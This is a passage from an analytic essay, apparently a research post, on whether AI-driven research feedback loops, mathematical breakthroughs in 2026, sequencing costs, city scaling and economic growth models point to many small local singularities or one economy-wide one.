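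The feedback effect here is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The timing supports this, because in February 2026, when the steep line begins, Claude was leading less than 1% of research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's automation is unlikely to have been far enough ahead of Anthropic's to explain a sevenfold change.

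gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more detailed version of the ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply everything it had learned in the meantime, using computing power that had been growing all along. A dam that breaks releases water much faster than the river fills it, and the rate says little about the river.

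The earlier line is also unusually flat. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models had improved little on this measure by GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet they became far more capable, because OpenAI was improving the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in a reply from Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. Three OpenAI models with almost the same loss, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137.

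Loss is also hard to use as a measure of growth because its lowest possible value is unknown. It cannot fall to zero, since nobody can predict every word of a text. If the lowest value for OpenAI's sample is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, where OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, removed almost half of the avoidable error. If the lowest value is 0.3, the same fall removed only about a quarter. The same graph is therefore consistent with quite different growth rates. According to Mowshowitz, who doubts it, Ord has also raised the possibility that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement.

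The loss figures therefore show that one part of AI research has sped up sharply, but they don't give a value for r, because two straight lines can't show whether the rate was still rising after February, as it would in a loop with r above 1. The evidence from Anthropic is better because METR examined the causes directly, and it supports the view that an AI loop has begun to matter within the past year.

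### What could slow the AI loop

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, though Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published report. The loop still takes time, because each new model has to be trained. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so new generations arrived a month or two apart. Each may have taken longer to develop, since a company can work on several at once. According to gw, the largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates.

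If each generation of models took three months to train and had twice the ability of the last, ability would grow 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. More efficient training could shorten the three months, and Ord expects it to do so for a while before the time reaches some minimum. Some other loops are already very short. An agent can rewrite the instructions and software tools around its own model in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same.

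A field with a short feedback loop can also run out of good ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so anyone can test an idea within minutes. They have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record without human help. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, shortened the run by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spend roughly $2,500 on each further 1%, mostly on ideas that fail, so with $10,000 they would have shortened it by about 4%. Newer models may well do better, but fast tests were not enough to produce explosive progress here.

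Finally, a loop may accelerate only some abilities. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord notes that progress could level off where no such check exists, even if AI's efficiency became unlimited. One measure of ability can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If A is the average time between a system's mistakes at some task, A becomes infinite when the system stops making them. The singularity would then be local, because it would mark the date when one kind of problem was solved.

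An acceleration may not stay inside one company. Anthropic behaved somewhat like UberTool when it removed what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's report, as METR discloses. But its rivals are close. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft tested a model on OpenAI's own sample and reported a loss of 0.819, similar to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2008 Hanson expected information leaks and shared standards to keep competitors close.

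### Cities that must innovate ever faster

Feedback loops can also produce a series of bursts. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, found that larger cities produce more wealth and inventions per person. A city's output of either is roughly proportional to N^b, where N is its population and b is greater than 1. For American patents b is about 1.27, so a city twice as large has about 2.4 times as many patents.

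They assume that a city spends its output partly on maintaining its present population and partly on growth. If Y is a constant that reflects the city's technology, R the yearly cost of maintaining a person and E the cost of adding one, then

dN/dt = (Y·N^b − R·N)/E.

If b is greater than 1 and the city is already large enough to cover its maintenance, the first term dominates and N approaches infinity at a finite date. The exponent b has the same role as r. A real city would run short of resources before then and decline. A major innovation can prevent the decline by changing the conditions and starting a new cycle of growth, but the next crisis arrives sooner because the city is now larger.

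For a large city, the time until the crisis is proportional to N^(1−b). With b at 1.15, a typical value for economic output, a city that doubles in size between innovations has about 10% less time in each cycle than in the one before. If the first cycle lasts 50 years, the next ones last about 45, 41 and 37, and all the cycles together last roughly 500 years. Infinitely many innovations would have to occur before the end of that period, so Ord's condition on generation times applies here too. If the intervals shrink this way, a long series of small singularities still leads to a large one. The model predicts a crisis once people cannot innovate any faster.

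The model's main weakness is that b comes from comparing many cities at one time. A city that doubles in population need not become like one that was always twice as large. Bettencourt and colleagues found successive periods of faster-than-exponential growth in New York's history, but one city's record cannot show that the pattern is general.

### Combining inventions

A feedback loop could also come from having more inventions to combine, even if researchers became no cleverer. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If a fixed share of all pairs led to a new invention each year, the number of inventions would grow at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, which makes r equal to 2. *On Singularities in Combination Models of Technological Innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) examines whether the number would then become infinite.

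They found that whether the number of inventions can reach infinity depends on how many earlier inventions a new one requires and how quickly inventions become obsolete. If old inventions lose their usefulness gradually and never completely, the number can reach infinity under some conditions. If inventions have a typical lifetime, after which they quickly become useless for new work, it never does. Obsolete inventions accumulate, people can build only on recent ones, and growth slows until it is linear.

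Even where inventions last, someone has to find out which combinations work, and in drug research that can take years of trials. Fields also differ in how long their results stay useful. A theorem stays available once it is proved, while a trick that speeds up training on one generation of chips may be useless on the next.

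## Sudden accelerations in single fields, from past technologies to mathematics in 2026

A field can also speed up without a feedback loop when one new method or material carries it further in a year than it had advanced in the previous hundred. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched history for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. The group measures a jump by extending the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential, and calculating how many years ahead of that trend the new level arrived. It counts jumps of at least 10 years and classes those of at least 100 years as large.

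Suppose the size of the largest ship afloat had been growing by 2% a year and a builder then launched a ship twice as big. A doubling at that rate takes 35 years, so this is a 35-year jump. AI chips' performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, so a sudden doubling there would be a jump of only 1.7 years. The measure therefore favours slow-moving technologies, in which a modest improvement can equal decades of progress at the usual rate.

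### Jumps worth a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large. All 88 occurred in 20 of the trends, so a technology that jumped once often jumped again. The speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic jumped at least seven times, twice by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. Some jumps depend heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that abruptly and clearly brought more than a century of progress on some measure.

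Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. At the rate chemical explosives had been gaining power for their weight, matching the first atomic bombs would have taken about 6,000 more years, according to Discover Magazine. Penicillin cures syphilis, but American deaths from the disease did not jump even ten years ahead of their earlier trend. Deaths depend on how many people catch a disease and how many get treatment, so they can fall gradually even after a drug improves dramatically.

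AI Impacts picked trends in which it already suspected a jump, so it treats its results as only a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar technologies.

A jump also differs from a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose two technologies have both doubled every ten years. The first suddenly quadruples, then goes back to doubling every ten years, so it stays 20 years ahead of its old trend. The second never jumps but starts doubling every five years. After 20 years both have improved 16-fold, but after 40 years the first has improved 64-fold and the second 256-fold. A search for jumps would find the first and miss the second, because the second makes only two years' worth of progress at the old rate each year. A jump also may not last. Since Concorde stopped flying in 2003, passengers have crossed the Atlantic more slowly than they could before.

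The idea of many small singularities requires that the rate of progress in individual fields rises, or at least that these fields keep making sudden jumps. It also matters whether a field's own progress drives the acceleration, since an outside cause can stop at any time, and whether the acceleration speeds up other fields.

### The cost of reading a genome

The cost of gene sequencing, or reading the chemical letters in DNA, is unusually well recorded. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked it since 2001 at the centres it funds. The figures up to October 2007 are for the Sanger method, which reads one fragment of DNA at a time in each thin tube. The figures from January 2008 are for second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments at once, and a computer then pieces the fragments together.

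| Period | Cost per human genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to mid-2022 | $7,700 to about $500 | 2.6 years |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell from $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $340,000 in October 2008, a drop that would have taken seven years at the earlier pace. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes this as a decade of cost reduction in a single year, which is a slight overstatement. The whole steep decline lasted just over four years and brought as much progress as about 16 years at the earlier pace.

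The rate of improvement therefore rose almost fourfold, but only temporarily. Since 2012 costs have fallen more slowly than before the new machines arrived. In 2010, when a genome cost less than $40,000, Physics Today (2010) wrote that the price seemed to be dropping tenfold a year and reported a prediction that it would reach $1,000 within a couple of years. The institute's figures came close to $1,000 only in the second half of 2015, so extending the steep part of the curve in 2010 gave too early a date, as it can with any S-curve.

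The new sequencing machines combined new chemistry with digital imaging and computers fast enough to assemble the fragments. NHGRI also pushed the field from outside by setting a goal of a $1,000 genome, the price at which it expected sequencing to become part of routine medical care. Cheap sequencing did little to make the next sequencer cheaper, so a feedback loop was not driving the field's progress.

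The price has since fallen to half of that, but NHGRI leaves out the cost of identifying and interpreting the variants in a genome, which doctors also need. Skilled people still do much of this work, though R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* mentions a children's hospital in Boston where AI models have helped researchers diagnose genetic diseases. According to Scannell, genetics also helped end the long decline in drug research around 2010. But the cost of reading a genome has fallen about 14,000-fold since 2007, while drug approvals have only roughly doubled.

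### Mathematics from April to November 2026

The fastest acceleration on record in any science may be the one in mathematics in 2026. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what had once taken them weeks or months, though no single result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. The main results since then are these:

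| Announced in 2026 | Result | Found by | Problem posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | Unreleased OpenAI model | 1946 |
| July | Jacobian conjecture is false in higher dimensions | Claude Fable | 1939 |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | At least ten years earlier |
| 8 September | Fluid flow can break down in finite time (Navier–Stokes) | Stronger internal OpenAI model | 2000, as a prize problem |
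| 6 October | Results on 372 problems | Internal OpenAI model | Various dates |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture, among others | OpenAI models | 1991 |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | 1859 |

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured was possible. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Within weeks, human mathematicians improved the result substantially.

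Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It puts the cost of the computing that found all ten at roughly $2,000. One result concerns quantum parallel repetition, the question of how quickly two players' chance of winning falls when they must win many copies of a game at once and may share quantum-linked particles. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on this question as a graduate student. An earlier model had made little progress on it only a month before.

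The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. Such a breakdown is a singularity in the literal sense, and OpenAI's model proved that it can happen. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the company's effort to 1 September, a week before the announcement. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours (Aaj Tak, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*), the equivalent of one agent running for about a century.

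The much broader October release contained more than 700 papers on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given its agents. The agents had solved each of the 372 at least in part. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), a solution took on average as much computing as three hours of reasoning with a publicly available model. One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies, under the field's usual assumptions, that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

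Another October paper proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of a certain function govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and the hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had ruled out such zeros only in a region that narrows further up, but OpenAI's model ruled them out in a strip of constant width. Six weeks later, Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis.

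A result from October on multiplying tables of numbers can be measured in AI Impacts' terms. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and mathematicians had reduced it to 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the new value as 2.25. This came nearly 1,000 years early if one extends the trend from 1990 to 2024, but about 13 years early if the trend starts in 1969. Both count as jumps, but only the first would rank with the atomic bomb. Nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

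### Proofs that a computer can check

Much of this work went into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers from the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, examined the proof with several independent checkers and certified it within a day. Two of the checkers have been formally proved to be unable to accept a wrong argument.

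A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, and even a small difference between that statement and the Riemann hypothesis could mean the hypothesis was not proved. The volunteers therefore also confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

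The October papers came with fewer checks. OpenAI at first supplied Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the share of main results with a Lean version later reached about 42%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, all from a group of papers without Lean proofs, and revised fourteen others. Seventeen withdrawals and revisions among more than 700 papers is a low rate, but specialists had only begun to read the papers.

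On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of certain quantum field theories, including the one that describes the force inside atomic nuclei, and that it had finished a Lean version of an important part. It gave the details only to a small group of physicists, so outsiders cannot judge even the statement of the results, let alone the proofs. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) objects that the announcement does not make clear exactly what the theorem covers. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases called for immediate publication.

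A checked proof may still explain nothing to a reader. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People are trying to understand it, partly by shortening it. Within about two weeks they had cut its 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 in an extremely compressed version, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

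### Whether the rate of discovery has risen

Announcement dates make results seem to arrive more suddenly than they do, because companies hold results back. OpenAI's model found its proof in quantum field theory on 9 September, nearly seven weeks before the company announced it.

The October release also came from one sweep through a stock of open problems that mathematicians had built up over decades. A model that becomes able to solve 9% of such a stock can do so within weeks, and after that, more results require harder thinking or new problems. So a single rise in ability, with no further improvement, would produce a large burst of theorems that soon fades. On a chart of theorems per month, this burst would at first look like a lasting acceleration.

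The evidence so far points to several successive rises in AI's mathematical ability. One model failed to solve the quantum parallel repetition problem, and another solved it a month later. An internal version of Astra produced the August results, and OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The Riemann hypothesis went from partly to fully solved in six weeks, although two different companies did the work. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers judged that within a year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

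Ordinary research has also sped up. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026) quotes a November post in which Aaronson mentions an AI-assisted proof by Yupan Liu about how much a person can learn by questioning an all-powerful quantum computer. Aaronson writes that the proof would have been among the top results in complexity theory in 2025, but that now he had to remind himself it had happened.

The rate has therefore risen for at least half a year, too short a time to show that it will stay high. Defector suggests that it might not, because good conjectures are scarce and mathematicians have usually formed new ones during long struggles with old ones. If AI settles the old ones in hours, those struggles disappear, and the rate of important theorems would then fall to the rate at which somebody poses important questions. AI may learn to pose them too. Mowshowitz notes that nobody can yet show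 that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but he expects that to change soon.

### What happened to the mathematicians

In July, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic and expected AI to complement their work. Younger mathematicians were much more pessimistic a few months later. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. According to Aaj Tak, 9% had become more likely to stay, and about 76% expected AI to make permanent academic jobs harder to get.

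Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through departments' mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone replied before the October release, and the answers might have been even gloomier after it. One respondent feared that employers would expect each applicant to have dozens of papers, many of which the applicant would not fully understand.

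Submissions to at least one leading conference have doubled, without a matching increase in the number of people able to judge them. STOC, an annual meeting on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, although the organisers had limited each author to five. They also required a video of an author explaining each paper, because AI had made it much easier to write papers without understanding them.

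After the Navier–Stokes proof, 28 Fields medallists also protested in an open letter, arguing that AI companies were using open problems to test their models and might close off lines of research without producing any understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. In a dispute over credit, two mathematicians at New York University who had been working on Navier–Stokes asked whether OpenAI's model had drawn on their unpublished research. OpenAI denies that it did. Some of the survey's respondents have become reluctant to share unfinished work. If that reluctance spreads, it will slow human mathematicians' work.

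This resembles the "social shear" that Hal Finney imagined in 1998, in which laboratories produce ideas faster than society can absorb them. In mathematics, the slow step is now understanding the results. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm can use one that nobody fully understands, but for many mathematicians understanding was the purpose of the work, so for them the field may have sped up much less than the production of theorems.

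### Why mathematics and code moved first

In 2021 a model that OpenAI had trained on school arithmetic scored 55% on a test where children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, models have since advanced to unsolved problems largely because answers in mathematics are right or wrong. During training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make successful reasoning more likely. Marking doesn't require waiting for real-world results, such as a patient recovering or a factory opening, so the number of attempts depends mainly on computing power.

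Checking also helps after a result is finished. Volunteers needed a day to certify the Riemann proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. By contrast, the main results of the Phase 3 trial of Insilico's lung drug will take about three years.

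The same explanation fits the work of rebuilding old video games. Publishers usually sell only a game's machine code, and hobbyists try to write source code that produces the same program. Volunteer teams used to need years for one game. By October 2026, AI agents were doing much of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. An agent can compile its version, compare the result with the original and correct the differences, as often as necessary. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that month that it would close because AI had undermined the community side of the work.

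Here too the rate rose because of something from outside the field, since the hobbyists did not develop the AI. But the supply of old games is limited, and a perfect reconstruction cannot be improved. The burst will end when the agents have reconstructed the games that people care about. The work could still benefit other fields modestly by making other old software easier to repair.

AI has done worse on research without a clear right answer. In a July 2026 test described by R&D World, researchers gave leading AI agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The researchers behind those projects scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and kept pursuing approaches that weren't working. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents were older than the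 models behind the October results. Still, they failed in a field where computers run all the experiments, so avoiding physical experiments was not enough for them to succeed.

An automatic check allows fast learning only once there is a model able to learn from it. Chess programs could always check whether they had won, yet they improved steadily for decades, and Lean had existed for more than ten years before these results. The final check can also come later, as it did for most of October's results. Mowshowitz notes that, in the published records of its reasoning, the model spends a large share of its effort checking its own work.

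### One technology behind several bursts

Most of the push in mathematics came from outside the field. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the famous prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The companies had commercial reasons, since proving a famous theorem advertises a model. Practice on mathematical problems did make the models better at reasoning. But a feedback loop within mathematics would require the new theorems themselves to lead to better models, and they have not yet done so. If the companies lost interest, mathematicians could still rent the existing models, at perhaps a few hundred dollars per result, but they might have to wait for better ones.

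The theorems have mostly helped neighbouring fields so far. The unit-distance result soon led to at least five further papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A wider effect might come from another result of 26 October, a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers rely on it, including work on databases and computational biology. Faster methods for those problems are now possible in theory, but researchers still have to find practical ones.

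Cryptography could be affected sooner. Aaronson wrote in November that several reliable sources had made him virtually certain that AI companies were holding back at least one major result in the field. He had not seen the details and did not guess which codes might be at risk. Such a result would force banks and governments to spend years replacing their encryption, which would show that sudden progress in mathematics can have large consequences elsewhere without speeding anything up.

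Mathematics, theoretical computer science and software reconstruction all sped up within a few months of each other. General-purpose models of the same kind improved, and progress followed wherever a computer could check the answers; the fields did not set each other off. Weather and protein prediction sped up earlier with separate, specialised networks, so they are better examples of independent bursts. The events of 2026 fit the idea of many small singularities because the results are still concentrated in a few fields. They also fit the idea of a single singularity, in which a general technology reaches the easiest fields first. Aaronson, who thought November felt like the start of a singularity, hoped it would be one only for "our little corner of the world".

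The two readings lead to different predictions for fields where checking is slow. After the October release, the economist Kevin Bryan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said an AI company's first priority should be to do the same for medicine, cancer and batteries. In those fields, laboratories and hospitals still have to check the results.

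## Whether local accelerations add up to an economy-wide one

American income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, even though single industries have sped up many times and electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that period. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, many separate bursts, each fading as another begins, can add up to steady exponential growth.

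Whether a fast-growing technology can accelerate overall growth depends on its share of the economy, and on whether that share rises or falls as the technology gets cheaper.

### An input that grows by 50% a year

Suppose businesses spend 5% of their costs on computing and 95% on everything else, such as labour, buildings and materials. The amount of computing they use grows by 50% a year, and the amount of everything else by 2%. Output then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by cost share (treating both as continuous rates):

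0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4%.

This is more than double the old rate, but it lasts only as long as computing keeps its 5% share. What happens to the share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, businesses increase their use of it, relative to those inputs, by about σ%. When σ is 1, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price, and the share stays at 5%. When σ is below 1, the two kinds of input are poor substitutes and computing's share shrinks. When σ is above 1, they are good substitutes and its share grows. The ratio of computing's share to the share of everything else changes each year at a rate of

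(1 − 1/σ) × (50% − 2%).

The table gives the growth of output, with computing's share of costs in brackets.

| Year | Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | Fixed shares (σ = 1) | Good substitutes (σ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% (5%) | 4.4% (5%) | 4.4% (5%) |
| 5 | 2.2% (0.5%) | 4.4% (5%) | 5.8% (8%) |
| 10 | 2.0% (0.04%) | 4.4% (5%) | 7.8% (12%) |
| 20 | 2.0% (almost 0) | 4.4% (5%) | 14.7% (26%) |
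| 30 | 2.0% (almost 0) | 4.4% (5%) | 25.2% (48%) |
| 50 | 2.0% (almost 0) | 4.4% (5%) | 43.5% (86%) |

With poor substitutes, output growth returns to 2% within ten years, even though computing is still growing by 50% a year. Even infinite computing would give only a one-time increase in output of about 5%. With good substitutes, output growth approaches 50%, but slowly: after five years, it is only 1.4 percentage points higher than in the fixed-share case.

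In this example, computing never grows by more than 50% a year. If businesses can spend their extra output on more computing, growth can be faster. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes this loop, in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Standard growth models typically predict explosive growth when AI lets capital replace labour very effectively.

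### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when inputs or products are poor substitutes for one another. Farms, for example, became much more productive, but people did not buy enough extra food to make up for its lower price, so farming's share of the economy shrank. Spending moved towards work that improves slowly, including many services, and the whole economy's growth rate moved towards that of this slower work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

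In a "weak link" economy, the scarcest tasks limit output. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened some rubber seals, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. In Jones's example from computing, a computer can invert a large matrix, or table of numbers, very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

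Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the most that an economy could gain from perfect machines. Suppose machines do certain tasks in unlimited quantities, those tasks make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ, which must be below 1, measures how well tasks can replace one another. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. The table uses their estimates that software makes up 2% of the American economy and that cognitive work, which a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up a third.

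| Tasks that machines do without limit | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The gain from unlimited software is small in every column, but the gain from unlimited cognitive work could be modest or enormous, depending on a number that nobody can measure well for tasks machines have not yet taken over. These figures probably understate the gain, because "nothing else changes" means that people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they became builders or nurses instead, the remaining tasks would be less scarce and output would rise further.

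The weak-link argument needs one more assumption to fit the history of computing. If σ were 0.5 and the set of uses were fixed, computing's share of costs would have almost vanished within ten years. But Jones's chart shows that the information technology industry's share of American output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985.

The model of Aghion and colleagues can explain this. Falling prices reduce machines' share of the economy, but that share rises as machines take over new tasks. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Eventually people do almost none of the tasks, yet the economy grows at a steady exponential rate and labour still earns about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Steady growth is therefore compatible with rapid automation and also depends on it,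 since growth would fall if machines stopped taking over new tasks.

### Simulations of future growth

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) up to 2023 would not have happened. Tasks that improved slowly soon limited the gains from using better machines for the same tasks. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

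The estimate depends on when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti got these dates by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". Based on the tool's figures, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They then simulated the future with a model in which automation and research speed each other up. In one simulation, machines everywhere keep improving at the average pace of American business. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with no acceleration. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

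One number, Φ, accounts for most of the difference. It plays the same role as the exponent r in the equation for feedback loops, so growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the first simulation and 2.06 for the second. When Φ is below 1, growth per person eventually settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With n at 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.99 would give 99%. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, so the model is a poor guide to the distant future. Its more useful result is that weak links delay the acceleration even when growth is bound to explode. With Φ at 2.06, the simple feedback equation reaches infinity after about 23 years, whereas the full model takes about 40.

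If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at those tasks. But in the slower simulation, this future looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which machines take over everything, so we can't tell from today's growth figures which is coming.

Critics think automation proceeds too slowly in Jones and Tonetti's model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk in which Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. It expects at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. An economy growing by 13% a year doubles in under six years, and one growing by 30% doubles in under three. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider disagreement largely to how seriously economists take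 weak links. Both sides can still agree on how growth might explode. Jones and Tonetti cite several earlier models, including one that Epoch AI published in 2025, in which growth may explode once AI automates both production and research. Growth can also explode in their own model once the last weak links are gone.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by a similar amount each year rather than by a similar percentage. With additive growth, the percentage growth rate halves each time productivity doubles. This need not contradict the long record of 2% growth in American incomes, because incomes also rise when workers get more equipment or education. But if the finding is right, new technology would have to keep increasing the yearly gains in productivity just to make it grow exponentially.

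### Nordhaus's seven tests

William Nordhaus looked for early signs of the good-substitutes case in American data. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and σ is 1.25. Growth stays modest for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes entirely from capital's rising share of income. Labour's share falls towards zero, but the economy grows so fast that wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80.

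Nordhaus tested one prediction about what consumers buy and six about production.

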